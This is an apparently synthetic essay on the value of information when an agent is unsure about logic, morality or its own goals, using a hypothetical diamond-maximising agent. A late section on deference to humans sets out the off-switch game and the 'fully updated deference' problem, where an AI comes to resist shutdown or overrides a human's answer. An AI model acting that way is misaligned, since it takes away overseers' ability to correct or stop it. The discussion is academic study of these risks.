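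Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* relaxes the rules of probability so that an agent has to be consistent only across the possibilities it hasn't yet ruled out, some of which may contain contradictions it hasn't noticed. For example, suppose a logic student is checking whether a formula is true in all four rows of a truth table. If she treats each row like a fair coin flip, she starts with a probability of 1/16 that the formula is true in every row. This probability doubles after each success, to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1, and a single failure takes it to 0. At every stage, her current probability is the average of the two values it could have next, which is the condition Skyrms used to separate learning from other changes of mind. The formula for the value of information then works as before, with the result of a calculation in place of the result of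 an observation.

Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof doesn't specify what probabilities an agent should have before then. Their own method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. A slow process proves theorems one after another as trading goes on. The prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that a computer could run efficiently can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

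"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that produces such prices and proves that it has several desirable properties. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" long before it could calculate the digit. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, so an agent that reasoned this way would have a principled reason to wait for its own conclusions.

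Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical. It wastes computing power and may take an extremely long time to behave well. It also doesn't "think about what to think about", so an agent can't use it to decide whether another hour on the problem is worth an hour's delay. An agent that tried to settle that question by thinking more could go on forever. Harris suggests that at any moment the agent has only two options, to decide now or to decide after more deliberation, and should take whichever looks better given what it currently thinks. For example, someone who sees a five-cent coin in the gutter shouldn't deliberate for long about whether to pick it up.

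The market also sets prices for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a market that paid out on proof would measure only the probability that a sentence is provable. Logical induction instead uses every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects basic logic, so even an unprovable sentence can have a positive probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. If neither has a proof, the price settles between $0 and $1, and more thinking never moves it to either end. An agent can therefore assign a reasonable probability to a claim and still gain almost nothing by thinking about it further.

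### What the diamond maximiser could work out

Some of the diamond maximiser's uncertainty is logical. Suppose it has adopted the bridge principle that carbon-14 counts if the designers would say so after a thousand years of argument, and that it has a complete description of their brains and surroundings. Their answer is then the output of an enormous calculation that the agent could, in principle, run.

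Thinking can also reveal awkward consequences of an interpretation. The narrow interpretation requires a stable nucleus. Some physical theories predict that protons eventually decay, though nobody has observed this. If they do, no nucleus is stable forever, and on the narrow interpretation there has never been any diamond. An agent that had overlooked this might replace "stable" with "lasts at least a billion years". Or it might lower its probability for the narrow interpretation and become interested in experiments on proton decay, which had seemed irrelevant to its goal.

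Logic alone doesn't require either response. The agent also needs a premise such as "it is probably possible to satisfy my goal". That seems sensible, but people have had impossible goals. Alchemists, for example, spent centuries looking for a potion that would make them immortal. People who disagree about this premise can give each other arguments, but they have no calculation to redo, as they would if they disagreed about a digit of π. How much the arguments are worth depends on whether they tend to lead people to the right answer.

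### What moral information is worth

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that we should value moral information in the same way as empirical information. They define moral information as anything that ought to change someone's confidence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. Learning more about what matters can change what people do, just as a weather forecast can. If people should weigh their options by how good each would be under different moral views, the usual formula for the value of information applies to finding out which view is right.

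The main example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She can fund the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. She believes that every $100 it receives provides one extra year of healthy life, so the grant would provide 100,000 extra years. Or she can fund campaigns against keeping hens in cages. She believes that every $100 spent on these campaigns lets 3,800 hens live cage-free for their lifespan of about a year, so the grant would help 380 million hens.

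She is 99% sure that living cage-free has no moral value for a hen. She gives the remaining 1% to the view that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is right, the grant for hens is worth 3.8 million life-years. Its expected value is 1% of that, or 38,000 life-years, so she should choose the malaria grant.

What should she pay to learn which view is right? There is a 99% chance that the answer wouldn't change her decision. There is a 1% chance that she would switch to hens and gain 3.7 million life-years. The information is therefore worth 0.01 × 3,700,000 = 37,000 life-years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity. If the money had to come out of her $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million of it. In a second example, about a student who can't decide between helping her family and helping strangers abroad, MacAskill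 and colleagues calculate that she should be willing to spend sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics. (That is the most she should pay for certainty. A few years of study might teach her most of what she needs.)

Because the foundation cannot buy certainty, MacAskill and colleagues also consider what she should pay to find out which view the philosophical arguments favour. If the arguments favour the true view 90% of the time, whichever view that is, there is a 10.8% chance that they will favour the hens. Most such results would be wrong, so getting one would raise her confidence from 1% to only 8.3%. She would still switch to the grant for hens, because it is the better one once her confidence exceeds 2.6%.

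| How often the weight of argument is right | Confidence that hens matter if the arguments favour them | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | about $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | about $300,000 |
| 70% | 2.3% | nothing |

In general, information with reliability q is worth 136,000q − 99,000 life-years, which falls to zero when q is about 73%. The diamond maximiser has a similar threshold. When it gave a probability of 0.6 to the principle that intent decides and 0.4 to the principle that chemical role decides, learning which was correct was worth 16, but no experiment could reveal it. Reflection would be worth 5.6 if it were 80% reliable, and nothing if it were less than about 69% reliable.

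### Where the reliability comes from

The 90% figure assumes that the arguments would probably favour the hens if hens matter and probably wouldn't if they don't. A foundation head who thinks philosophers would reach the same conclusion either way, perhaps because of their temperament or their teachers, should pay nothing for that conclusion.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest a rough way to estimate the value of reflection, based on how often studying ethics has changed your mind in ways that seem justified and how much better your decisions then were. In a footnote they discuss the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that frequent changes of mind may just show that someone was overconfident each time. They reply that self-interest and conformity probably make people too slow to change their moral views, and that studying ethics exposes people to more arguments. They also think philosophers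 are more likely than the public to believe that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

None of this shows that the changes tend to be in the right direction. A student who agrees with whichever book she read last will have changed her mind often, and by this method she should expect to learn a lot from the next book. Counting only justified changes would exclude her, but deciding which changes were justified already requires a view about what counts as a good moral argument. MacAskill and colleagues point out elsewhere that Locke, Mill, Marx and Singer changed history, which shows that moral philosophy has influence. But Locke and Marx disagreed about private property, so if there is a right answer, at least one of them influenced people on that subject while being wrong about it.

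The averaging condition also applies. The 90% case meets it because the foundation head's possible later levels of confidence, 8.3% and about 0.1%, average to her initial 1% when weighted by how likely each is. A year of study would fail the condition if she expected it to convince her whatever the arguments were.

The calculation also assumes that a healthy human year is worth the same on both moral views. MacAskill and colleagues, discussing vegetarianism, show that someone can bring animals closer to humans in value either by valuing animals more or by valuing humans less. Suppose the 1% view values a human year at a hundredth of what the 99% view does, and still values a hen's cage-free year at a hundredth of a human year. Switching to hens then gains the equivalent of 37,000 life-years on the 1% view instead of 3.7 million, and perfect information is worth about $37,000 instead of $3.7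 million. Philosophical argument might also help her choose between these scales, but she would need to know how reliable it is on that question.

### Rita and the oracle

The foundation head is unsure only about what matters, but Russell considers an agent, Rita, who is unsure how to make decisions. She has a sticker worth 32 to her and can swap it for a gamble on a fair coin. Heads wins her a coffee mug worth 96, and tails leaves her with nothing.

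Rita is sure that one of two theories is right, and gives each a probability of 0.5. One is standard expected utility, on which the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. The other is the cautious, risk-weighted theory with r(p) = p², on which the gamble is worth only 0.25 × 96 = 24, so she should pass. An oracle offers to tell her, for free, which theory is right, and she will then do what that theory recommends. This gives her three options, with four equally likely situations:

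| Option | Standard theory right, heads | Standard theory right, tails | Risk-weighted theory right, heads | Risk-weighted theory right, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Oracle | 96 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The standard value of asking the oracle is 40, the average of its row. Rita has a 3/4 chance of getting at least 32 and a 1/4 chance of getting 96, so the risk-weighted value of asking is (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22.

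| How Rita rates her options | Gamble | Pass | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the standard theory | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| By the risk-weighted theory | 24 | 32 | 22 |
| By the average of the two | 36 | 32 | 31 |
| By the average, using each theory only where it is right | 36 | 32 | 40 |

On both theories, asking the oracle is worse than taking the gamble, even though Rita would learn the truth about what she is unsure of for free. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because Rita might stop maximising expected utility when she hears the answer. The coin lands the same way whichever theory is right, so asking the oracle amounts to choosing at random between gambling and passing. A random choice can't be better than the better of the two options on either theory.

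Averaging the theories' ratings doesn't help, since the oracle then comes last with 31. Russell shows that the same problem affects every rule that ranks one option above another whenever all the theories do. He fixes this by using each theory's rating only for the situations where that theory is right. If the standard theory is right, the oracle leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48 on that theory. If the risk-weighted theory is right, the oracle leads her to pass, which is worth 32. The average is 40, so she should ask. Under this rule, it is never wrong to consult such an oracle. But the rule conflicts with both of the theories Rita began with, since on both she should not ask.

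The repair creates a surprising problem, which Russell illustrates by imagining Rico, who follows the repaired rule and is unsure which of the same two theories is right. Rico can pass and keep 23, or take a gamble whose payoff depends on two coin tosses and on which theory is right.

| Which theory is right | Payoff for two heads | Payoff for heads, then tails | Payoff if the first coin lands tails |
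|---|---|---|---|
| The standard theory | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| The risk-weighted theory | 96 | 0 | 32 |

If the standard theory is right, the gamble is worth 23, the same as passing. If the risk-weighted theory is right, the gamble is worth 22, so Rico should pass. Now suppose he can see the first coin for free before he chooses. If it landed heads, the risk-weighted value of the gamble rises to 24. If it landed tails, the value is 32. Rico would therefore gamble whatever he saw. Since looking has the same result as committing to the gamble, and he currently prefers to pass, he should refuse to look.

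Someone who always accepts the truth about decision theory must therefore sometimes decline to learn an ordinary fact about a coin, as long as a cautious theory might be right. Russell finds this conflict puzzling and leaves it open. Perhaps Rita shouldn't always consult the oracle, or perhaps truths about how to choose take priority over facts about coins.

An agent that is unsure only about its values can avoid this conflict, which arises because the risk-weighted theory sometimes favours avoiding evidence. An agent that gives that theory any influence will sometimes avoid evidence too. The broad and narrow interpretations of diamond assign different utilities to outcomes, but an agent can maximise expected utility under either. If this is true of all the views it is considering, Russell's result allows it to value information from both observation and reflection. The diamond maximiser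 could then welcome both a mass spectrometer reading and a good argument about isotopes. Russell's result would no longer apply if reflection led the agent to doubt expected utility theory itself.

### When free information about how to choose is safe

Harris asks when an agent can be sure that free information, including information about decision theory, won't have negative value. He assumes only that the agent never values an option above its best possible value or below its worst. Under this assumption, the agent can be sure exactly when, whatever message it might receive, whichever option then looks best would look at least as good as the best option looks now.

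He illustrates the danger with an imaginary decision theory called Worse, which ranks an agent's options in the same order the agent already does but gives each a lower value. If the agent learns that Worse is right, it will make the same choice but value it less.

Rita's oracle fails the test because her best option is now worth 36 on the averaged ratings but will be worth 32 if the oracle favours the risk-weighted theory. She still gains 4 by asking on the repaired rule, so this failure doesn't mean that she should refuse. But the guarantee is missing, and an agent that judged everything by its worst possible value might refuse. Much useful information fails in the same way, including a forecast of rain for someone planning a picnic.

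The diamond maximiser's information passes because the agent has a safe option. Its best choice now is the carbon-12 process, worth 60. If it learns that the narrow interpretation is correct, that process is still worth 60, and if it learns that the broad one is correct, it can get 100 from carbon-14. So an agent with an option that is acceptable on every interpretation risks less by learning which one is correct.

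But the guarantee depends on how the agent judges information. Harris values a message by how good the agent's options will look once it has the message. By that measure Rico should look at the coin, because his best option never looks worse afterwards. On Russell's analysis, Rico refuses because he judges looking by how the resulting payoffs look to him beforehand. The condition therefore reassures only agents that are content to adopt their later attitude to risk. Harris also thinks these results cast doubt on informal arguments like those of MacAskill and colleagues, which assume that information about what to do can't have negative value.

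### Whether people who reflect come to agree

If reflection leads towards the truth, we might expect people who have spent years on the same arguments to agree more and more. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. They received 931 replies from the staff of 99 leading departments in 2009, and 1,785 from a wider group in 2020. The table shows the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

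| Question | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes 56%, no 28% | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Duties 26%, consequences 24%, virtues 18% | Duties 32%, consequences 31%, virtues 37% |
| Newcomb's problem: take one box or two? | One 21%, two 31% | One 31%, two 39% |
| Do you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds a perfect copy elsewhere? | Survive 36%, die 31% | Survive 35%, die 40% |

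In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. An extremely good predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Everyone accepts that people who take only the closed box usually leave richer. The disagreement is about whether that makes it the rational choice, so watching more people play wouldn't settle it.

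The figures show little sign of convergence. Among philosophers who picked a side on Newcomb's problem, the share choosing two boxes fell from about 60% to 56%. The more popular answer to the copying machine case changed. The comparison is rough because the surveys reached different groups and, in 2020, people could endorse several answers. That is partly why the shares for all three ethical theories rose. A better test would follow the same people for decades and record which arguments they had heard.

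The 2020 survey also included a question about eating animals. About 48% thought that eating both meat and other animal products is ordinarily permissible, and about 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. The foundation head's question is slightly different, since someone can eat eggs and still care how farmers keep the hens. But if she planned to pay $2.3 million to find out which way philosophical opinion leans, she might be disappointed that it is almost evenly split.

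Disagreement limits how reliable individual thinkers can be. If Newcomb's problem has one right answer, at most 56% of the philosophers who chose a side in 2020 were right. One picked at random would then be too unreliable to be worth consulting, by either the foundation head's threshold or the diamond maximiser's.

A majority can be far more reliable than its members. If a thousand philosophers each had an independent 56% chance of being right, the majority would almost always be right. But if each had a 44% chance, the majority would almost always be wrong, and we can't tell from the survey which is the case. Philosophers also aren't independent, since they read the same papers and teach one another. An error in a famous argument can mislead hundreds of them at once, and surveying more philosophers won't cancel it out.

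Lasting disagreement doesn't prove that a question has no answer. Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that Pierre de Fermat wrote down in about 1637, was true even though nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. But mathematicians largely agreed throughout about what would count as a proof, whereas philosophers often disagree about both the answer and what would establish it. Two people who both think that a goal should follow the chemistry may disagree about carbon-14 because one of them has made a mistake, and a longer conversation could find it. If one cares about chemistry and the other about permanence, they may still disagree however long they talk, even if neither makes a mistake.

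The diamond maximiser could look for this kind of disagreement in itself by giving a hundred copies of itself the same arguments in different orders and comparing their conclusions. If half settled on each interpretation depending on which argument they heard first, the agent would have no reason to wait for any one copy's conclusion. If they all agreed, it would know that the order of the arguments didn't matter, but it still wouldn't know that the copies were right, because they would all have inherited the same starting assumptions.

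## How an agent acts on uncertainty it cannot resolve

An agent can run out of useful observations and arguments and still not know what its goal covers. It still has to do something with its material, even if it only leaves it in the warehouse. Yudkowsky claims that uncertainty about values works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. If none could, the agent acts just like one with a single utility function and no doubts about it.

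### The coin in the sealed box

In Yudkowsky's example, the correct utility function is U₁ if a fair quantum coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails. Explosives destroyed the coin in its sealed box before anyone saw how it had landed.

Let s range over the possible outcomes of an action a, and let e be anything the agent might observe. Provided that the coin has no influence on these outcomes, the expected utility of a is

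EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | a, e) · [P(heads | e) · U₁(s) + P(tails | e) · U₂(s)]

The explosion left no traces, so every observation is equally likely after heads and after tails. By Bayes' rule, both probabilities in the bracket then stay at 0.5 whatever e is, and the bracket becomes

Ū(s) = 0.5 · U₁(s) + 0.5 · U₂(s)

This function is the same for every e, so the agent chooses as if it had always had the utility function Ū, in which the two probabilities are constant weights. Replacing several possible utility functions with their probability-weighted average is called marginalising.

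Waiting can't help the agent with the coin, because a year spent searching the rubble would leave the weights at 0.5 and so wouldn't change which action is best. Evidence about the outcomes can still be valuable, as it is for any agent with a fixed goal.

If such a coin decided whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, the diamond maximiser would count each unit of carbon-14 diamond as half a unit. The carbon-14 process would be worth 50 and the carbon-12 process 60. A second agent, whose designers had written "carbon-14 counts half", would make the same choices in every situation.

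The agent that values cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and at 10 if he didn't, is in a better position. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to Oswald having done it, and it could instead have pie, which it values at 9 either way. (The pie, the 0.7 and any numbers below without a named source are invented.) Cake has an expected utility of 8.6, so the agent would choose pie. If it could first find out who shot Kennedy, it would have pie with probability 0.7 and cake worth 10 with probability 0.3, for an expected utility of 9.3. That is 0.3 more than pie alone, so it should give up as much as 0.3 in utility for the answer.

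But Yudkowsky adds that the Kennedy agent will never be absolutely sure. After reading every document, it might have a probability of 0.95 and no more evidence to find. Cake is then worth 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.1, and the weights 0.95 and 0.05 are now constant, like the coin agent's. So the Kennedy agent also ends up marginalising, but later and with better weights.

### Where the claim needs qualifying

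The coin example shows the importance of the agent's own view of whether it may still be able to make an observation that would settle the question. "Conceivable" is too weak a word for this, because such an observation is easy to conceive of even here, where someone could have opened the box before the explosion.

This gives the agent a reason to keep U₁ and U₂ instead of replacing them with their average, Ū. If a diamond maximiser later learned that there was a camera in the box, the footage would be worth 20 to it if it had kept both functions, the same as calculating the digit of π was, but nothing if it had kept only Ū.

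The derivation also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. A cautious agent that follows the risk-weighted theory with r(p) = p² values the carbon-14 process at 25 if a lost coin determines whether it is worth 100 or 0. If carbon-14 definitely counted half, the same agent would value the process at 50. It would therefore swap the process for one worth 40 on either interpretation in the first case but not in the second, so uncertainty that nothing can resolve still affects its choices.

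A more basic difficulty is that adding two utility functions requires a common scale. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* therefore represents each standard of evaluation by a function that gives every option a number, since a ranking from best to worst isn't enough. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier points out that decisions based on averaging utility functions depend on how one represents them.

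Doubling every utility on one interpretation can change an unsure agent's choice, as it did with plans A and B. Raising that interpretation's weight from 1/2 to 2/3 would have had the same effect, because the choice depends only on the weight multiplied by the scale. The Kennedy agent's 0.7 also affects what it expects to find in the archives, but the coin agent's 0.5 has no effect on what it expects to see. Someone watching the coin agent therefore couldn't tell a more probable interpretation from one measured in smaller units.

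### When no answer is correct

The coin did land one way, so the 0.5 is a probability about a fact the agent doesn't know. If it is indeterminate whether carbon-14 counts, there is no such fact, and it is unclear why the agent should average at all.

J. Robert G. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, studies this kind of choice using Peter van Inwagen's imaginary machine, the Cabinet. It alters a man named Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether the man who comes out, Omega, is the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. Before Alpha enters, a broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha invests $100 now. Alpha could instead spend the $100 on a party.

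| Alpha's choice | Utility if Alpha is Omega | Utility if he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject the offer and have the party | 10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet killed half its users and left the rest unharmed, Alpha could average the two outcomes by their probabilities. Investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. In the indeterminate version, he may know exactly what will happen to every particle in his body, but he has no probabilities to use in an average.

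Williams uses the idea of a *sharpening*, a way of drawing a precise boundary that respects all the clear cases. Alpha is Omega on some sharpenings and not on others. Williams's rule permits an option if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or reject. He should then pick at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

The rule does not allow compromise. The diamond maximiser could also have a third option, a process that yields 50 units of carbon-12 diamond and 40 of carbon-14.

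| Process | Broad interpretation | Narrow interpretation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Carbon-12 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Mixed | 90 | 50 | 70 |

An agent that marginalises over the interpretations picks the mixed process. Williams's rule excludes that process because it isn't best on either interpretation. He gives a similar example of a patient on the borderline between life and death. A doctor who doesn't know whether the patient is alive might sensibly choose a cheap, mediocre treatment. But if this is indeterminate, Williams's model permits only the expensive treatment or no treatment.

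That seems harsh, and Williams doesn't claim to have proved it right. He aims to show how random choice could be rational here, and only sketches why one might want it. Alpha would be treating Omega as someone else if he always ignored Omega's interests, and as himself if he always gave them full weight. If he invested only when the reward was large enough, he would be acting as though he were partly Omega, which Williams thinks fits best with theories on which truth comes in degrees.

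An agent that accepts such a theory could also defend averaging by saying that carbon-14 is diamond to degree 0.5, in which case the 0.5 need not be a probability. Williams also assumes in his argument that identity is what matters in survival, which Parfit denied. And Williams's own rule needs weights to set the odds for the random choice, so he still has to explain where they come from.

Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, applies the same approach to people whose values conflict. On this view, someone torn between loyalty and honesty faces a choice under indeterminacy.

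### Adopting an answer

Choosing at random causes trouble when an agent has more than one choice to make. After Alpha invests, the broker might offer to refund half his money if he cancels Omega's payment. Accepting is best if Alpha isn't Omega, so the rule seems to permit it. But accepting would leave Alpha $50 worse off than if he had rejected the first offer, whether or not he is Omega. Williams therefore requires later choices to fit earlier ones. Once Alpha has invested, he should ignore the sharpenings on which investing was a mistake.

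The philosopher Adam Elga raised a puzzle about waiting. The broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1, to decide five minutes later. Alpha knows that if he accepts, he will then choose at random. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, compared with 100 for investing now. If he isn't, waiting is worth −94, compared with −90 for rejecting now. Waiting is second best either way, so the rule forbids it, even though Alpha would gain money and lose no options by accepting.

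Williams thinks Alpha should take the money, and suggests several ways to get that result. In one, Alpha assesses complete plans, such as "wait, then invest", and takes only actions that belong to a plan that is best on some sharpening he hasn't yet discarded. In a more ambitious proposal, which Williams calls mind-making, Alpha forms the belief that he is Omega, or that he isn't, knowing that the choice is arbitrary. If Alpha expects to act rationally later, then on the sharpenings where he is Omega he expects to invest after the delay, which makes waiting worth 101. On the others he expects to reject the investment, which makes waiting worth −89, and waiting is now the best option on both kinds of sharpening.

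Tossing a coin is still a mistake on this account, even with the same extra payment. On either sharpening, the coin would be as likely to pick the wrong option as the right one, and tossing it wouldn't commit Alpha to an answer that could guide his later choices.

A diamond maximiser that chose one interpretation would end with a fixed utility function, as the coin agent does, but the function would be one of the original two rather than their average. If it chose the broad interpretation, it would run the carbon-14 process and count all 100 units. It would have no more reason than the coin agent to wait for evidence. Alpha has a reason to delay, but only because someone pays him a few dollars to do so.

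### Deferring to people who know the answer

An uncertain agent can let someone better informed take over. Some AI researchers hope to make AI systems safe this way. *The Off-Switch Game (2016)* describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human stop it.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a robot, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. If she declines, he books nothing, so asking has an expected utility of 18. As long as Alice knows what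 she wants and answers accordingly, Rob never expects to do worse by asking.

Yudkowsky's objection to relying on this is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has three candidate utility functions:

- **U₁:** humans want blue paperclips.
- **U₂:** humans want red paperclips.
- **U₃:** humans want yellow staples.

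The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against U₁ and leaves U₂ and U₃ equally likely. Suppose the AI could score 100 on the correct function if it knew which one that was, and that making the wrong product scores 0. Humans know which function is correct but are less capable, so they would score only 60.

| What the AI does | Expected utility |
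|---|---|
| Picks one product, or makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets the humans switch it off and take over | 60 |
| Stays on, learns the answer from the humans, then acts | 100 |

If the first two rows were the only options, the AI would let the humans switch it off. More candidates would strengthen the case for deferring, because a guess would be less likely to be right. But the third option is better than both, so the AI has a reason to question the humans and none to obey them. Once it has its answer, it gains nothing by deferring. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist the off switch now.

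This would do no harm if one of the three functions were correct, but humans may want something that isn't on the list. The AI would then ask for their favourite colour, learn that it is red, and fill the world with red paperclips.

If the designers tried to prevent this by making the question unanswerable, so that the AI never finishes updating, they would also remove its reason to defer. Deferring is worth 60 only because what the humans do depends on which function is correct. That dependence makes their behaviour more likely under one function than the other, so the AI can learn from it. Without it, the humans are as likely to make the wrong product as the right one, and letting them take over is worth only 30. The AI would then do better to marginalise, and would resist the off switch like any agent with a fixed goal.

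The humans might instead do something that is good on both remaining functions, which would not reveal which one is correct. But a more capable AI could probably do that better.

### Replies and proposed ways out

In an exchange with Yudkowsky published on Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell replied that an AI would maximise its average utility function only if it could gain no more information. Until then, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also objected that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. With a broader set of candidates, he argued, it should move towards what people want. Even if its final function were 0.1% off, people would probably fare much better than they could on their own.

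Yudkowsky replied that the AI would stop asking once more information was no longer worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone now knows how to state, the AI's average over the remaining interpretations would then be far from what people value. Even a perfect rule wouldn't produce an AI that allowed people to switch it off, although nobody would need to.

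Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Including the truth among the candidates isn't enough to rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no amount of behaviour can distinguish a sensible reward function R from its reverse, −R, without an assumption about how people make mistakes. If an AI gave each a probability of 0.5 and averaged them, it would get 0.5R − 0.5R = 0 and have no preferences. With 0.8 on R and 0.2 on −R, the average is 0.6R, which ranks everything as R does. Whether averaging gives a good result therefore depends on the probabilities the AI started with.

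Russell also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action. An AI that isn't sure the humans would allow this, perhaps because it is blocking a railway line, should ask about it too. This seems right while the AI is unsure of their answer, but it doesn't cover an AI that has finished learning and knows they would object.

Another idea is to build an AI that believes its own conclusions will be worse than the humans', however much evidence it has seen. But an ordinary agent would treat this belief as more evidence, correct for it, and trust the corrected conclusion. Yudkowsky compares the problem to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. He doesn't know whether any theory built for that puzzle would help.

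More recent work suggests that deference can fail long before an AI has learned everything. In a second version of the hotel example, Neth makes Rob more confident, with values from −10 to 90. Booking outright now has an expected value of 40, while deferring, which means asking Alice and doing what she says, has an expected value of 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, booking outright is better. Good's theorem still holds, so Rob can't expect to do worse by hearing her answer and then deciding for himself. But the theorem doesn't imply that he should do what she says, and if her answers are wrong 2% of the time, he will book the hotel whatever she answers.

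Rob's refusal is reasonable if his initial probabilities are reasonable. Neth worries that designers would then have to get those probabilities right, when they wanted an AI that defers so that they wouldn't have to get everything right at the start. He also notes that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a real AI could hardly have the certainty about its own future updating that Good's theorem requires.

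*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game (2025)* likewise shows that, in its model, when the human isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The proof doesn't show that uncertainty is enough to make the robot defer.

### Waiting because tastes may change

People can also have a reason to wait even if they would learn nothing about their present values. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose between menus, which are sets of options from which they will later pick one. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

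Ahn and Sarver (2013) illustrate this with a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak. Say that each is equally likely, and that the dish she turns out to want will be worth 10 to her and the other one 4. Ordering either dish now is worth 7, while keeping both available is worth 10. The general formula for a menu A is

V(A) = Σₜ P(t) · maxₓ Uₜ(x)

where t ranges over the tastes she might have and x over the items in A. It has the same form as the first part of the formula for the value of information, with future tastes in place of the results of an observation. The 3 that she gains by waiting is just like the value of a signal.

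A diner ordering a meal for tomorrow may be wrong about her tastes, or her tastes may change while she waits. If she orders steak and then realises that she has never liked it, her order was a mistake that evidence could have corrected. But if she likes steak today and goes off it by tomorrow, she was right about her tastes when she ordered. Even complete knowledge of what she values today might not tell her what to order for tomorrow.

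An agent's choices between menus may not reveal the probabilities she has in mind. According to Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, existing models in Kreps's tradition can't separate beliefs about future tastes from the strength of those tastes, which is the same problem the coin agent has with weights and scales. Sadowski addresses it by letting choices between menus depend on outside information. Ahn and Sarver instead combine a person's choice of menu with what she later picks from it, which identifies both beliefs and strength of taste if she anticipates her later choices correctly. People may also want flexibility without having a particular change in mind, and Nehring (1999) connects this desire with unforeseen contingencies.

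Waiting makes sense for the diner because she already wants tomorrow's dinner to suit tomorrow's taste. A diamond maximiser with a settled goal might have no such wish. Suppose it now accepts the narrow interpretation and sees a 0.5 probability that it will switch to the broad one within a year. Under Kreps's formula, applied to its possible future goals, keeping both processes available is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. By its present goal, waiting is worth only 30, because there is a 0.5 probability that it would later make carbon-14 diamond, which it now considers worthless. Running the carbon-12 process today is worth 60, so it should do that instead of waiting.

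The calculation changes if the agent cares now about satisfying whatever goal it will have later, because it then has a reason to wait for a change it can't bring about itself. If it could adopt either interpretation whenever it liked, it could adopt the broad one today and get its 100 units without waiting.

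## Deciding whether to wait when it is unclear that an answer exists

Before the diamond maximiser decides how long to wait, it has to judge whether observation, reflection or nothing at all could settle whether carbon-14 counts. It could stop waiting and choose if it knew the question had no answer, or weigh a useful signal against what it would lose by delaying if it knew one was coming, but it knows neither.

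### Checks an agent can make beforehand

The simplest check is to write down how likely each possible result of the awaited observation is under each interpretation. Each result of a more precise measurement of carbon-14's half-life is equally likely under both interpretations, so by the equal-likelihood test the measurement can't help. For an unread letter from the designers, the agent might put the probability that the letter excludes carbon-14 at 0.9 if the narrow interpretation is correct and 0.2 if the broad one is. As with the notebook, assigning these probabilities requires a bridge principle, so the check can also reveal one the agent hadn't noticed it was using.

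An agent may write 0.5 in both columns because it has good reason to think the result doesn't depend on the interpretation. It may also write 0.5 because it doesn't know how the two are connected, and that ignorance doesn't show that waiting is useless. Also, the agent can check only observations that somebody has thought of.

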